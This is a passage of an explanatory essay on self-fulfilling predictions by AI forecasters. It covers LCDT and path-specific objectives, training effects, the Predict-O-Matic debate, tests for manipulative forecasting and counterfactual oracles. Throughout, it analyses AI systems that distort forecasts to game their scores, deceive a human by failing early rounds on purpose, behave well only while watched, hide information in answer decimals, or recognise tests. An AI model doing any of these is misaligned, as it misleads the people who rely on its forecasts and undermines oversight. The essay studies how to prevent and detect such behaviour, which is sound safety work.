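2. When it has to choose, it finds every path from its own decision to another agent's decision, or to a later decision of its own, and cuts the last arrow in that path.
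3. It assumes that the other agents respond to a fixed guess about what it will do (a "prior"), whatever it actually does.
4. It picks the option with the best effects in the edited model.

Suppose a predictor using LCDT guesses that it is equally likely to print 60% or 90% for the bank. Depositors' reactions would then make the chance of a run 60% or 90%, so the predictor prints the average, 75%. Once depositors read this, the true chance is about 77%. If the predictor had instead guessed that 10% and 90% were equally likely, it would have printed 50%.

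Shimi and Hubinger don't know how an agent should compute this prior, but they report that it makes no difference in their test problems. They explain that the prior matters only when the agent can affect some later quantity without going through another agent, and a second agent that the first could have influenced also affects that quantity. A public forecast meets both conditions, so the prior can determine the predictor's answer. The predictor affects its score directly through the number it reports, and the depositors affect the same score by deciding whether to withdraw their money.

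LCDT removes several incentives to deceive. In one test problem, an agent earns a reward each round for matching a human's action. It knows that action in advance in every round but the last. In the last round, the human copies the agent if it failed every earlier round, and otherwise acts at random. The last reward is large enough that an ordinary causal reasoner fails the earlier rounds on purpose. An LCDT agent assumes that it can't affect the human, so it matches the human's action whenever it can.

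In another problem, the agent can't tell whether an overseer is watching. Misbehaving under supervision earns one point and ends the game, while misbehaving after release earns four. An ordinary causal reasoner behaves well some of the time for a chance at the larger reward. An LCDT agent always misbehaves. Shimi and Hubinger count this as a success because the overseer catches the misbehavior during training.

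An LCDT agent is also blind rather than ignorant, because it cuts the arrows only when making a decision. The rest of the time, it can learn and accurately model how people react to it.

Of the four channels, LCDT handles the depositors and the ministry that chooses the next question well, because both are agents. A predictor using LCDT also ignores its copies, because causal reasoning takes their choices as given. LCDT also helps when a predictor assigns some probability to being a copy running inside a rival system. Ordinary causal reasoning gave such a predictor a reason to exaggerate, but its answer still affects the event through readers, and LCDT cuts that path.

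Hudson and Treutlein treat consequence-blindness as equivalent to following LCDT. They argue that a prediction can influence the world only through other agents, so a system that ignores its influence on agents ignores all its causal influence. This is not quite right, because a machine can act on a forecast without anyone making a decision. Suppose a power station's software starts a backup generator whenever the forecast chance that the generator will run exceeds 50%. Otherwise, the generator runs only when demand surges, which happens on 30% of days. An honest forecast of 30% has an expected penalty of 0.21. A forecast of 100% starts the generator and has a penalty of zero, so an LCDT predictor would choose it unless its model marked the software as an agent.

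There is a similar gap when a script chooses the next question. A predictor optimized for its total score can do better by giving answers that lead the script to easier questions, and this effect doesn't pass through any agent's decision.

### What counts as an agent

LCDT's protection therefore depends on which parts of the model are labeled as agents. Shimi and Hubinger acknowledge that the guarantees disappear if the labels are wrong. A very detailed model might represent a depositor as billions of interacting cells, none of which is an agent, so an LCDT predictor using it would have no links to cut. A coarse model has the opposite problem, as a commenter on the proposal observed, because a single part of it might represent both the people in a factory and the conveyor belts.

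Shimi and Hubinger hope that capable systems will form a concept of agency by themselves, as a language model might to predict text about people. They also suggest training the system to copy the human habit of treating things as agents. People tend to see agency in too many things rather than too few.

Marking too many things as agents under LCDT would severely limit a robot, which has to influence things to be useful, but a predictor only has to report a number. A developer could therefore mark everything in the world as an agent except the formula that computes the score. This avoids having to decide what an agent is, but it turns LCDT into the 2023 definition with a prior added.

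The score must also come from a formula. If a person decides how good an answer is, that person is an agent, so an LCDT system has no reason to prefer a right answer to a wrong one. Shimi and Hubinger acknowledge the general limitation, noting that their agent could not even ask someone to open a door. They think its best use is simulating people or other systems, which doesn't require it to influence anyone. For an oracle, the need for a formula limits LCDT to questions that a computer can grade, such as yes-or-no forecasts, and excludes essays and advice.

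Commenters also objected that the edited model can be inconsistent. An agent that considers burning someone's kite has to suppose both that the kite is gone and that its owner is probably still flying it. In the bank example, the predictor would believe that the newspaper is printing 75% while depositors react to 60% or 90%. One reply was that this is tolerable, because the contradiction exists only while the agent is choosing and doesn't damage what it learns.

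Shimi and Hubinger tried other ways of cutting the arrows, with little success. A milder version lets the agent consider its effect on one other decision before the cut, which is already enough to fail the deception tests. A stricter version also cuts the arrows between other agents, so the system can't model how they affect one another. It would be useless for forecasting bank runs, since depositors panic largely because other depositors do.

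### Cutting chosen paths in a diagram

A designer can avoid the word "agent" by listing the unwanted routes. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) shows how to read from a diagram what a system may have an incentive to observe or to control. The diagram has points for the system's actions, parts of the world and the system's objective, with arrows from causes to effects and no loops.

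*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) uses a test from this line of work. A system can have an incentive to influence something to raise its score only if a path of arrows leads from its action, through that thing, to the score. For the newspaper's predictor, one path leads straight from the forecast to the score, because the formula uses the forecast. Another leads from the forecast through the depositors and the bank to the score, so the predictor may have an incentive to influence the depositors. For the ministry's harvest forecast, no path runs through the grain, because it is already in the barns.

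Farquhar and colleagues then change what the system optimises. The designer marks as "delicate" the parts of the world that the system shouldn't use as a means to an end, and trains it only on the effects of its actions that don't pass through those parts. If the designer marks the depositors as delicate, the forecast still affects the score directly, but it is scored as if the depositors had responded to some baseline forecast s. The predictor then maximises S(p, f(s)) instead of S(p, f(p)), which is the blind predictor's formula with q = f(s).

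A designer can mark the power station's software as delicate too, without deciding whether it is an agent. But the designer has to think of it first, because the test only finds paths that are in the diagram. If the diagram for the harvest forecast shows just one question, the test finds no incentive to influence anything, even if the real predictor will answer fifty more questions and optimize its total score.

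Everitt and colleagues point out that the right diagram also depends on how the developer trains the system. Krueger and colleagues, for example, tested both ordinary and population-based training. A diagram of the ordinary training would not fit the population-based training, because it would omit the path from one round's answer, through the next round's score, to survival.

The diagram leaves out acausal links, so the test misses them. Ten copies of a predictor have no arrows between their answers, so by this test none of them has an incentive to influence the others. This is correct for causal reasoners, but a predictor that treats its choice as evidence about its copies can still gain by distorting its answer. Adding the shared code to the diagram as a common cause of all ten answers would not help, because the test follows arrows leading out of an action, and the arrow from the code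 leads into it. The test misses the link between a hidden answer and a rival's estimate of it for the same reason, since the predictor's design influences both.

Shimi and Hubinger also point out that their own diagrams show what the agent itself values, whereas Everitt's diagrams describe training. Cutting a path from the training reward therefore does not guarantee that the trained predictor will value only what remains. Bengio and colleagues instead use consequence invariance, which restricts the whole training process rather than individual paths.

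### Why two complete categories are not a checklist

Hudson and Treutlein describe causal and acausal influence as the only two kinds, while Hubinger and colleagues warn that their list of four channels is incomplete. The two claims are compatible because they answer different questions.

The two categories cover every dependence between a choice and the world, but only because "acausal" is defined as any dependence that doesn't run through cause and effect. Dividing dependences this way doesn't help anyone find particular ones. The list of four gives specific places to look, but nobody has shown that it is complete.

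The list omits the generator, a route that involves neither a reader nor another forecasting system. It also omits the influence a prediction can have on whoever records the outcome. Suppose a predictor gives a patient a 90% chance of pneumonia, and the radiologist making the diagnosis sees the forecast before examining a blurred X-ray. Although the forecast can't change the patient's lungs, it might change the recorded diagnosis, which determines the predictor's score.

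How much the gaps in the list matter depends on the method. A predictor that kept q fixed would ignore the generator and the radiologist even if its designers had never thought of them. But a designer who cuts paths one at a time needs a complete list, as does an auditor who tests a predictor one channel at a time. Passing tests for all four channels would therefore be only limited evidence of blindness, because the predictor could still be using a channel missing from the list.

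### What should replace the missing forecast

Whichever definition a developer adopts, the predictor needs some assumption about what depositors read. Hudson and Treutlein's proposed replacement, a fixed prior or a simpler oracle, provides one, but they don't specify which prior or oracle to use, and that choice matters a great deal for the bank.

| What depositors are assumed to read | Blind forecast | True chance after publication |
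|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 9.3% |
| 30% | 24.6% | 19.5% |
| 50% | 47.6% | 44.6% |
| Any number, all equally likely | 48.9% | 46.2% |
| 70% | 71.8% | 73.8% |
| 100% | 94.6% | 92.6% |

The predictor has no incentive to steer the bank in any of these cases, but whoever sets the replacement can steer it almost anywhere. The problem is worse in Hudson's intensive care example, where the choice of replacement affects how many patients die. If the replacement always prints a 50% risk of death, patients in the imagined hospital get no extra care, so the blind forecast is 90%. The real staff see that forecast and give extra care, and two in ten patients die. If the replacement always prints 80%, the imagined patients do get extra care, so the blind forecast is 20%. The real staff then give no extra care, and nine in ten patients die.

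Last month's forecast is a recent replacement that nobody has to invent. But if the developer updates it every month, the forecasts for the bank drift toward a fixed point, as the two companies' forecasts did. Oesterheld and colleagues study procedures of this kind and consider them potentially safer than direct optimisation, because the starting point determines which fixed point results, rather than the system choosing one to serve a goal. A developer who wants to avoid fixed points has to leave the replacement unchanged. Hudson and Treutlein add that the predictor must have no control over it.

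The developer must also decide which forecasts to replace. Suppose an economist reads the predictor's output and then publishes their own estimate. If the developer replaces only the predictor's output, depositors may still read much the same number in the economist's estimate. But the reason for replacing that estimate too would also apply to estimates by the economist's colleagues, and to the output of every trading program that uses their figures.

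Hudson and Treutlein find it hard to distinguish "oracles" from ordinary forecasters. They note that software already makes self-fulfilling predictions, citing the flash crash, a sudden market collapse. People can also make them without software, as when investors' expectations inflate an asset bubble. Excluding every machine that makes predictions isn't feasible, and because forecasting ability comes in degrees, any dividing line will exclude some harmless systems and fail to exclude others that the predictor could influence.

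### What blindness costs in accuracy

Oesterheld and colleagues explain that a large gap between a forecast and the truth is a problem even if the forecaster has no bad motive, because readers can't safely base a decision on a forecast when the true chance could be far above or below it. A blind predictor doesn't try to close this gap, so the size of the gap depends on how strongly readers react and on what replaces the missing forecast.

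In the earlier example, the only accurate forecast (the fixed point) was 60%, and readers moved the true chance by 0.4 points for every point of forecast. If the replacement is 50%, the blind forecast is 56% and the true chance after publication is 58.4%, an error of 2.4 points. The best-scoring forecast was 80%, with an error of 12 points. In this case the blind predictor is less accurate than one that reports the fixed point but much more accurate than one that maximises its score, and it moves the outcome less than either.

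More generally, if each point of forecast moves the true chance by r points, with r between zero and one, the blind error is r(1 − r) times the distance between the replacement and the accurate forecast. The error is at most a quarter of that distance, which happens when r is one half. A sensible replacement therefore keeps the error small when readers react steadily and in the direction of the forecast. The error is much larger when they react abruptly in the opposite direction. In the intensive care unit, it is 70 points with either replacement.

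If the newspaper published the replacement along with the forecast, careful readers could correctly interpret 47.6% as the chance of a run had the newspaper printed 50%, but most depositors would probably just see the 47.6%.

### Beliefs that affect their own truth

Philosophers have a similar dispute about what a rational person should believe when believing something changes whether it is true. Much of the dispute concerns examples from Hilary Greaves's *Epistemic Decision Theory* (2013), which challenged the view that accuracy is the fundamental aim of belief.

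In one example, Bob is about to leap across a chasm, and his chance of success equals his confidence that he will succeed. Every degree of confidence is therefore a fixed point, but his belief is guaranteed to match what happens only if he is certain he will succeed or certain he will fail. In another, Emily can plainly see a child in front of her, and ten more children are in a summerhouse. Each of the ten has a one-half chance of coming out if she is certain that the first child is there, and all of them come out if she is certain that the first child isn't there.

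If Emily believes the evidence, her expected squared-error penalty is 2.5, or 0.25 for each of the ten children in the summerhouse. If she denies that the first child exists, she adds one point to her penalty but makes the other ten children predictable, so her total is 1. Greaves argued that any plausible theory based on accuracy would imply that Emily should accept this "epistemic bribe", although doing so seems plainly irrational. A predictor that spoils one answer to make later ones easier makes a similar trade. Oesterheld and colleagues note that the believers in Greaves's examples need several beliefs to gain from a false one, whereas their own results show that a single yes-or-no forecast is enough.

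Konek and Levinstein (2017), in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, reply that Greaves's argument confuses being in a state of belief with the act of adopting it. They borrow the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a man who shops from a list while a detective writes down what he buys. If the man buys margarine when butter is on his list, the mistake is in his shopping, but if the detective then writes down butter, that mistake is in the record. Beliefs are like the record, so we should judge them by how well they fit the world and not by how well they make the world fit them. Emily should therefore believe that the child is there, even though adopting the opposite belief would make her more accurate.

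This is essentially the blind predictor's rule, since it evaluates a belief while holding the state of the world fixed, and it has the same gap. Konek and Levinstein assume that people know their own beliefs, so Bob knows how confident he is and therefore knows his chance of success. Whatever his confidence, he finds that it fits the world perfectly. Every fixed point satisfies the rule, so Bob can't use it to choose among them.

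In *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief*, Carr discusses a yoga student whose chance of managing a handstand equals the student's confidence. Greaves found it intuitive that only certainty of success or certainty of failure is rational in such cases. Carr rejects this and favours rules that ignore a belief's effects, but argues that the aim of having true beliefs can't justify these rules, because someone with only that aim would take the effects into account. Until philosophers find another justification, Carr considers the rules "just so much uninterpreted formalism".

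Konek and Levinstein think that a believer who ignores these effects is still pursuing accuracy, properly understood. Carr disagrees. A developer can want blindness to them for safety whoever is right, but if Carr is right, a developer can't assume that training a system to be accurate will make it blind.

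## What ordinary training produces, and whether one could tell

Developers usually train a forecasting system on questions whose answers are already known and reward it for accuracy. Hudson and Treutlein point out that the model's own predictions never affected the outcomes in such data, so developers can't tell from its accuracy in training whether it is a blind predictor or an aware one.

On a resolved question, such as whether it rained last Tuesday, the response function f is flat, meaning that the right probability q stays the same whatever the model predicts. The aware predictor's objective, S(p, f(p)), therefore becomes S(p, q), the blind predictor's objective. Both report 70% when they believe 70%, and both expect a penalty of 0.21. They differ only once people read their forecasts. If each then advised the newspaper about the bank, the aware predictor would announce that a run was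 certain, while a blind predictor that assumed depositors had read 50% would announce a 47.6% chance of one.

Collecting more data of this kind doesn't help, and neither does the standard check of testing on held-out questions, because their answers are fixed too.

The training data may well show that forecasts influence events. Decades of news include reports of polls that changed votes and credit ratings that ruined companies. But the model made none of these forecasts, so training leaves open whether it will apply what it learned about forecasts to its own. Arguments about the default outcome are therefore about which policy training is more likely to find.

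### Why training might produce blindness

Hudson and Treutlein argue that if training favours simpler policies, it should favour one that just reports its probability estimate over one that also works out which report would earn the best score. Every good predictor has to estimate probabilities, and in training the second policy's extra calculation always returns the estimate it started with.

The extra calculation can also raise the predictor's penalty. Suppose an aware predictor mistakes an old question for a live one, where readers' reactions would move the chance of the event by 0.4 points for each point of forecast. It believes 60% but reports 80%, which raises its expected penalty from 0.24 to 0.28. Training then weakens whatever produced the exaggeration. But training does this only while the predictor makes such mistakes, and a question about the 2024 election is easy to recognise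 as old.

Gradient descent, the standard training method, provides a further reason. A commenter called interstice explained it in a discussion of Steven Byrnes's *Self-Supervised Learning and Manipulative Predictions* (2019). The method adjusts a model in small steps toward the correct output. If a model predicts that the EU will pass potato laws and the text has "corn laws" instead, the adjustment makes "corn" more likely at that point. The method never checks whether "potato" would have made the rest of the document easier to predict.

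janus (2023), in *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, applies this to language models. Their first and longest stage of training, called pretraining, consists of predicting text that people have already written, and the text doesn't change in response to the predictions. janus therefore calls pretraining consequence-blind, although it does reward a model for doing work on one word that will help with later ones.

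Caspar Oesterheld illustrated the difference in a comment. Suppose a model has to give the tenth Fibonacci number, 55, and then the eleventh, 89, which is the sum of the previous two. It could make the second task easier by answering the first with 55.0000000000034, which stores the ninth number, 34, in its decimals. Pretraining doesn't reward this trick, because the second task starts from the true text, "55", whatever the model answered.

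Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its own good attempts, removes that safeguard. The model continues from its own words, so an early answer can affect the reward for a later one.

### Why it might not

The simplicity argument supports less than full blindness. Hudson and Treutlein describe a question with two fixed points, at 80% and 30%. A predictor that maximises its expected score picks 80%, where the expected squared-error penalty is 0.16, compared with 0.21 at 30%. A predictor that simply reports its estimate doesn't favour either, but it still has to settle on one, and it may do so by modelling its own published answer, which a fully blind predictor wouldn't do. This may be why Hudson and Treutlein consider honest reporting a plausible default but complete blindness an unlikely one.

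Simplicity can also favour a predictor that is aware of its own influence. Hard forecasting questions reward general problem-solving, such as considering several options and comparing where each leads. A model that has learned to do this for chess positions or election campaigns might need little extra machinery to do the same for its own reports. Hudson lists learned search of this kind among the ways a predictor could come to exploit its influence even though no gradient passes through that influence. Another is that a model trained on history may generalise badly once it knows people are reading its forecasts.

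The training text also includes a lot of writing by people who choose their words for effect. A central banker who speaks about inflation knows that the speech will change it. A language model that imitates such a person will also imitate that choice of words, even if the model has no goals of its own. janus notes that a consequence-blind simulator of power-seeking people would still predict power-seeking actions.

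A growing share of training text comes from AI systems. When a model trains on the output of earlier models, the text depends partly on how models like it behave, and janus thinks nobody knows what effect this has. janus also reports that larger models often detect that they are generating text rather than reading it. Some readers doubted this and asked for a reproducible demonstration.

### The Predict-O-Matic debate

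Most of these arguments first appeared in a 2019 debate that began with a short story, Abram Demski's "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic". In the story, a company builds a machine that predicts everything, and the staff argue about what it will do. An intern warns that several predictions could each come true, so the machine will have to choose among them. A mathematician answers that the machine only adjusts its outputs to resemble past observations, which is different from planning to get a reward. Demski later said that none of the characters was meant to be right, because the subject is so complicated.

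John_Maxwell replied that such a machine would probably be a "dualist". It might know that a device called the Predict-O-Matic exists, but it would treat the device like any other object and would need special code to recognize it as itself. On this view, making self-fulfilling prophecies requires the extra step of checking whether a prediction would still be true after people had read it. A stock analyst might do this before publishing a column, but an ordinary learning algorithm never does.

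Evan Hubinger disagreed, arguing that a dualist machine stores its knowledge of how it predicts twice, once in the machinery that makes predictions and again in its picture of the device. A model that used one copy for both purposes would be simpler, and training favours simple models. Maxwell answered that the machine has no second copy unless its data describe the device in detail. The answer depends on what counts as simple in a particular training process, so neither of them could settle it by argument.

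In a separate exchange, Lukas Finnveden expected training to select for machines that find fixed points, and Maxwell didn't. Finnveden was imagining a machine that makes live predictions and learns from what happens afterwards, while Maxwell was imagining one trained on a fixed set of records. Once they saw this, they agreed that Finnveden was right about the first kind of machine and Maxwell about the second. Finnveden added that a company could easily switch from one kind of training to the other without noticing, because scoring a forecast against the news looks just like scoring it against an archive.

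Maxwell offered $100 for a clear account of how a dualist machine could go wrong. The winning entry imagines that the machine has picked up a false belief about the box on the desk, that it always makes whichever self-fulfilling prophecy leads to the most paperclips. A user asks whether some digital records will survive for a century. That depends on how carefully the user protects them, which in turn depends on the box's answer. If the box gives a low chance, the user will switch to paper and buy paperclips. So the machine predicts that the box will give the lowest self-fulfilling number, and since that number would be correct, the machine reports it. This makes the belief true, even though the machine has no goal of producing paperclips.

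In another accident Byrnes described, engineers ask a system to name a promising material for solar cells, then train it on articles about whatever it names. Suppose it gives pyrite a probability of 60% and hematite 40%, but articles about pyrite tend to be strange and confusing. If the system rates them a tenth as plausible as the clear articles about hematite, and counts this against the answer "pyrite", hematite rises to 87%. The system has then chosen its answer partly based on what it will read next.

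This is a mistake in reasoning. Naming pyrite guarantees articles about pyrite, so the strangeness of those articles is not evidence against the answer. Byrnes accepted this when interstice pointed it out, but expected practical systems to make the mistake sometimes, as people do. interstice replied that ordinary models already produce consistent probabilities and that the problem did not seem to occur in them. In the essay, Byrnes had asked for someone to test by experiment whether language models do this.

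### Drifting to a fixed point

A predictor can also arrive at a self-fulfilling forecast through ordinary use. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* describes users who keep asking a predictor the same question. Each new answer takes into account how people react to the previous one, so the answer keeps changing until the predictor gives the same answer twice in a row.

If the newspaper asked about the bank every morning and the predictor assumed that depositors were reacting to the previous day's paper, its forecasts would drift as the two companies' forecasts did. Each one would still be an honest estimate. In Hudson's hospital, the same procedure makes the forecast alternate between 90% and 20% indefinitely.

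Vanessa Kosoy gave a simple mathematical version in the discussion of Maxwell's first post. If the machine predicts A, then A happens 99% of the time and B 1% of the time. If it predicts B, then B always happens. The machine treats its predictions as having no effect, and it picks A or B at random in proportion to its estimates of how often each occurs. B happens slightly more often than the machine predicts it, so the machine's estimate of B gradually rises until it predicts only B.

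The speed of this drift depends on how the machine learns. If engineers retrain it on only the latest large batch of outcomes, the share of A predictions halves after 69 rounds. If it gives equal weight to its whole history, as in Kosoy's version, halving that share would take a history about 2^100 times as long. The drift therefore matters in practice mainly when people react strongly or when a system relies heavily on recent data.

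Demski suggested a case in which someone reacts strongly to predictions. A person often asks the machine what they will do next and tends to follow the answer. Their behaviour becomes more regular, which makes the predictions more accurate and therefore easier to follow. Together, the person and the machine reach a fixed point, even though the machine isn't looking for one. A machine that predicted this process might announce the end result immediately.

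Drift and score-seeking usually lead to different forecasts. In the running example where 60% is the only accurate forecast, a predictor that starts at 30% and keeps updating on readers' reactions moves to 48%, 55% and 58%, and ends at 60%. A predictor that maximises its score announces 80%. A self-fulfilling forecast is therefore weak evidence that a system is exploiting its influence, while systematic exaggeration is much stronger evidence.

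### How today's forecasters are trained

In 2019 all of this was hypothetical, because no machine forecast well enough for people to rely on it. In August 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported that AI agents held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines. In September, AI systems took the top two places. On a separate set of questions, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) found that ten professional forecasters beat the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, which is statistically a tie. The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

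People already act on such forecasts. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) describes meeting a founder who said his system had turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months. He explains that these systems are usually general models such as ChatGPT or Claude inside a program that guides them through a long research process. It is unclear how the Cup's leading entrants were trained, but for a system of this type, the underlying model's training matters most.

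Research groups that train models to forecast mostly use resolved questions. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes training an eight-billion-parameter model on about 50,000 forecasting samples plus 2,000 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) offers environments that replay events, so an agent can forecast the same event at several dates. *AlphaBet* (2026) also trains agents on resolved questions and rewards them with the negative of the squared-error penalty.

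*AlphaBet* argues that maximising this reward is the same as minimising the gap between forecasts and the truth. The argument assumes that the best attainable score is constant. This is true for resolved questions, but not when a forecast can make its outcome more certain, because the best attainable score then depends on the forecast.

The objective in *AlphaBet* also adds up an agent's scores over successive forecast dates, and in some versions the agent keeps a notebook between them. The objective is therefore not myopic in Hudson and Treutlein's sense. During training, good notes from January can improve the April forecast, but they can't change the event being forecast, such as when a bridge is finished. After release, an agent that had learned to care about its total score might find that some of its answers could change such events.

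*FutureWorld* (2026) describes training on live questions. An agent searches for evidence, makes a forecast and receives its reward once the outcome is known. Its accuracy generally improved over eight consecutive days of training, with each day's version tested on the same 500 questions. Live training doesn't by itself reward influence, because if nobody outside the experiment reads the forecasts, they can't affect the outcomes any more than they could affect past events.

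If people did read them, the effect would depend on how the training method compares forecasts. *FutureWorld*, *AlphaBet* and *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* all use GRPO, which samples several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose a company publishes one forecast from each group. The event happens once, so every forecast in the group is scored against the same outcome. The part of the penalty due to uncertainty is therefore the same for all of them and cancels out of the comparison, leaving a reward for being close to the true chance. In the running example, this training would move the model toward the fixed point of 60% rather than toward 80%.

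The cancellation would fail if each forecast had its own audience and its own outcome. For example, a hospital chain might try different forecasts on many similar patients and reinforce those that scored best. Forecasts that made outcomes more certain would score better, so the model would move toward 80%. The cancellation would also fail if a company chose between versions of a model by their live scores, as in the outer loops that Krueger and colleagues tested.

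These methods give both sides of the debate some support. Almost all training aimed specifically at forecasting uses outcomes the model can't affect, and Maxwell and Finnveden agreed that a machine would probably stay dualist under that condition. But the case for default blindness is weakest for general models, which companies train on a great deal of AI-written text and also train with reinforcement learning to pursue goals over many steps. The systems at the top of the rankings are probably built on such models.

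Developers also have a reason to move toward testing models on unresolved questions. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) warns that the answers to resolved questions may have been in a model's pretraining data, and recommends evaluating the model on questions that were still open when it was trained. This is sound advice for measuring skill, but it also brings evaluation closer to conditions in which a published forecast could affect its own score.

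### Tests a developer could run

One approach is to vary whether the model believes that people will read its answer. A tester could ask about the bank twice, saying once that the newspaper will print the model's forecast and once that it will print a columnist's forecast and keep the model's sealed. The newspaper prints a forecast in both versions because Naito and Shirado found that people react to the mere existence of a prediction. The tester would then do the same with a question about rain. A model that is more cautious in public should change both answers, while one that exploits its influence should make only its bank forecast more extreme and keep its rain forecast the same.

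A second approach is to create an event with known feedback. A computer program could draw the outcome at random, with a probability that depends on the model's forecast. The tester could show the model a record of earlier forecasts and outcomes, so that it would have to discover the feedback itself, as a deployed system would.

The most precise version states f explicitly and compares the model's report with the report each policy would give. The table uses four cases from earlier and assumes that a blind predictor answers as if readers had seen 50%.

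| Case | Blind forecast | Accurate once published | Best squared-error score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers move the chance by 0.4 points per point | 56% | 60% | 80% |
| Bank run | 47.6% | 10%, 60% or 90% | 100% |
| Backup generator | 30% | 30% or 100% | 100% |
| Intensive care | 90% | None | 70% |

The tester doesn't have to wait for events to resolve, because the test uses only the model's reports. If a model's answers to the first case have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, averaging a hundred of them gives a standard error of about one point, which is enough to tell 56% from 60%.

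An answer of 60% in the first case would be hard to interpret, because the model may reasonably have taken the question to mean which number would be right once printed. An answer of 80% is wrong on any ordinary reading and makes sense only as a way to score well. The tester could confirm this suspicion by switching to the logarithmic scoring rule, which lowers the best-scoring forecast from 80% to about 73%. A predictor that only reports its estimate should give the same answer under both rules.

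David Krueger proposed a different test in *Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test* (2023). A language model would play the game that Krueger and colleagues had used on small learners, in which cooperating lowers the reward now and raises it in the next round. A tester could tell the model its goal in words, but the result might depend heavily on the wording, so Krueger prefers to fine-tune the model with rewards that count only the present round. If the model still cooperated, Krueger would regard this as fairly strong evidence that the system is malign and would advise against deploying it.

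A search in December 2026 found no published experiment that runs any of these tests on a language model's forecasts, and Krueger's proposal reports no results. The nearest evidence comes from other tasks, such as the prisoner's dilemmas that Kundu and colleagues gave to language models. Hudson did produce manipulative predictors, but in a toy environment. The lack of published results is surprising, because the stated-f test would only require asking an existing model a few hundred questions.

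### Why passing would not prove blindness

Krueger notes that a language model may fail the test without having the fault being tested for, because it is imitating a person who would cooperate. A reader of the proposal considered this a central obstacle, since nobody can reliably distinguish a model's own behaviour from that of a character it is playing. Krueger suggested testing on material so unlike the training text that simple imitation wouldn't carry over, perhaps in an invented language.

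A passed test is even harder to interpret, because the model may lack the skill to exploit its influence. To work out what each of its possible answers would cause, a predictor needs something like the skill of making conditional forecasts, which say what would follow if some other event happened. Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) lists these forecasts as an open challenge for AI. A model without this skill will look blind to consequences, but a more capable successor may not be blind to them.

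The model may also recognise the test. Krueger's paper with the original game is probably in the training data of any recent model, and a short puzzle with a stated response function doesn't look much like a real question from a worried bank manager. Krueger therefore suggests more complex environments, and wants to catch a malign model before it becomes able to recognise that it is being tested.

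Even a model that has the skill and doesn't recognise the test could pass without being blind, for the same reason that training data can't settle the question. A thousand passes without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, that the model fails fewer than about 0.3% of tests drawn from the same source, but would show nothing about kinds of questions missing from that source or influence channels the tester hasn't thought of. Adding the tests to the training data would make the model behave well on them, but a model that always ignores influence would still score the same as one that ignores it only on questions like these.

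To go further, a developer would have to examine how the model arrives at its forecasts. janus writes that it would be "a huge success" to verify that a model's internal computation meets some standard of myopia, but that it isn't clear how to do it.

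## Predicting a world in which the answer has no effect

Old records can't teach a predictor to ignore its own influence, so a developer could create new cases in which people would normally have read the forecast but by chance nobody did. Armstrong and O'Rourke designed their counterfactual oracle around such cases.

### Hiding the answer at random

The procedure has four steps:

1. Someone asks the oracle a question that events will settle, such as whether a bank will suffer a run this month.
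2. The oracle answers, and a random draw then determines whether anyone may see the answer.
3. Usually the draw allows it. The operators shut the oracle down with a reward of zero, and only then read the answer.
4. Occasionally the draw hides the answer, which Armstrong and O'Rourke call an erasure. An automatic system stores the answer, waits for the outcome and scores the oracle.

They write the reward as

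R = I_E · S(F, o)

where F is the quantity in question, o is the oracle's answer and S is a proper scoring rule. I_E is 1 if the draw hides the answer and 0 if it doesn't.

For a yes-or-no question, suppose the draw hides a fraction h of the answers and the event has probability q₀ when nobody reads the forecast. A forecast p then has an expected reward of

h · S(p, q₀) + (1 − h) · 0.

The response function f no longer appears, because the oracle earns nothing whenever someone reads its forecast. The formula is now the blind predictor's with q = q₀, so the best forecast is q₀.

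Suppose the chance of a run on the bank is 50% when the newspaper prints no forecast. In the hidden cases, a forecast of 50% has an expected penalty of 0.25. The fixed point of 90% has an expected penalty of 0.41, and a forecast of 100%, which scored best when depositors read it, has one of 0.50. Training on hidden cases therefore distinguishes a predictor that ignores its forecast's effect on readers from one that relies on that effect.

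The draw has to be unpredictable and come after the answer. As Paul Christiano explains in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, a system that can't tell which cases the developer will score can't behave well only on those, so if it does well on them, it should do well on the rest.

Many scores are penalties, so the zero reward an oracle gets when people read its answer is better than anything it can earn when the answer is hidden. An oracle that could affect the draw would then try to make sure that people read its answers. In the version Hudson and Treutlein describe, the developer avoids this problem by not updating the model on answers that people have read.

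Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 invented companies. Without a published forecast, the profits ranged from 0 to 25. The network learned only from hidden cases, and its error on those fell to zero. Its published forecasts stayed too low because, under the profit rule given earlier, each company's profit ended up 30% above its forecast. This works out to a typical (root-mean-square) error of about 4.4.

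The procedure is most attractive when the answer can replace work. *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest* describes a competition for good questions to ask an oracle. The best entries asked what people would have achieved if they had done some difficult job themselves. For example, a committee could ask for the report it would otherwise spend a year writing. If the draw hides the answer, the committee writes the report and the automatic system compares it with the oracle's. Otherwise, the committee reads the oracle's version straight away. With a 1% hiding rate, the committee would write about one report in a hundred.

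### What a 1% hiding rate costs

A developer who hides 1% of answers learns from only 1% of the questions people ask. The eight-billion-parameter forecasting model mentioned earlier was trained on about 50,000 samples, and collecting that many hidden cases would take five million questions. A forecast about next July also can't be scored until then, and nobody may look at it in the meantime.

The table shows how much a developer could learn from 10,000 questions about events that happen roughly half the time. The last column is the standard error of the observed frequency.

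| Hiding rate | Answers users lose | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 16 points |
| 1% | 100 | 5 points |
| 10% | 1,000 | 1.6 points |

A developer could get by with fewer hidden cases by training the model on an archive first and using the hidden cases only to correct it. The model would then need them mainly to learn how to answer when readers would have reacted, which it can't learn from the archive.

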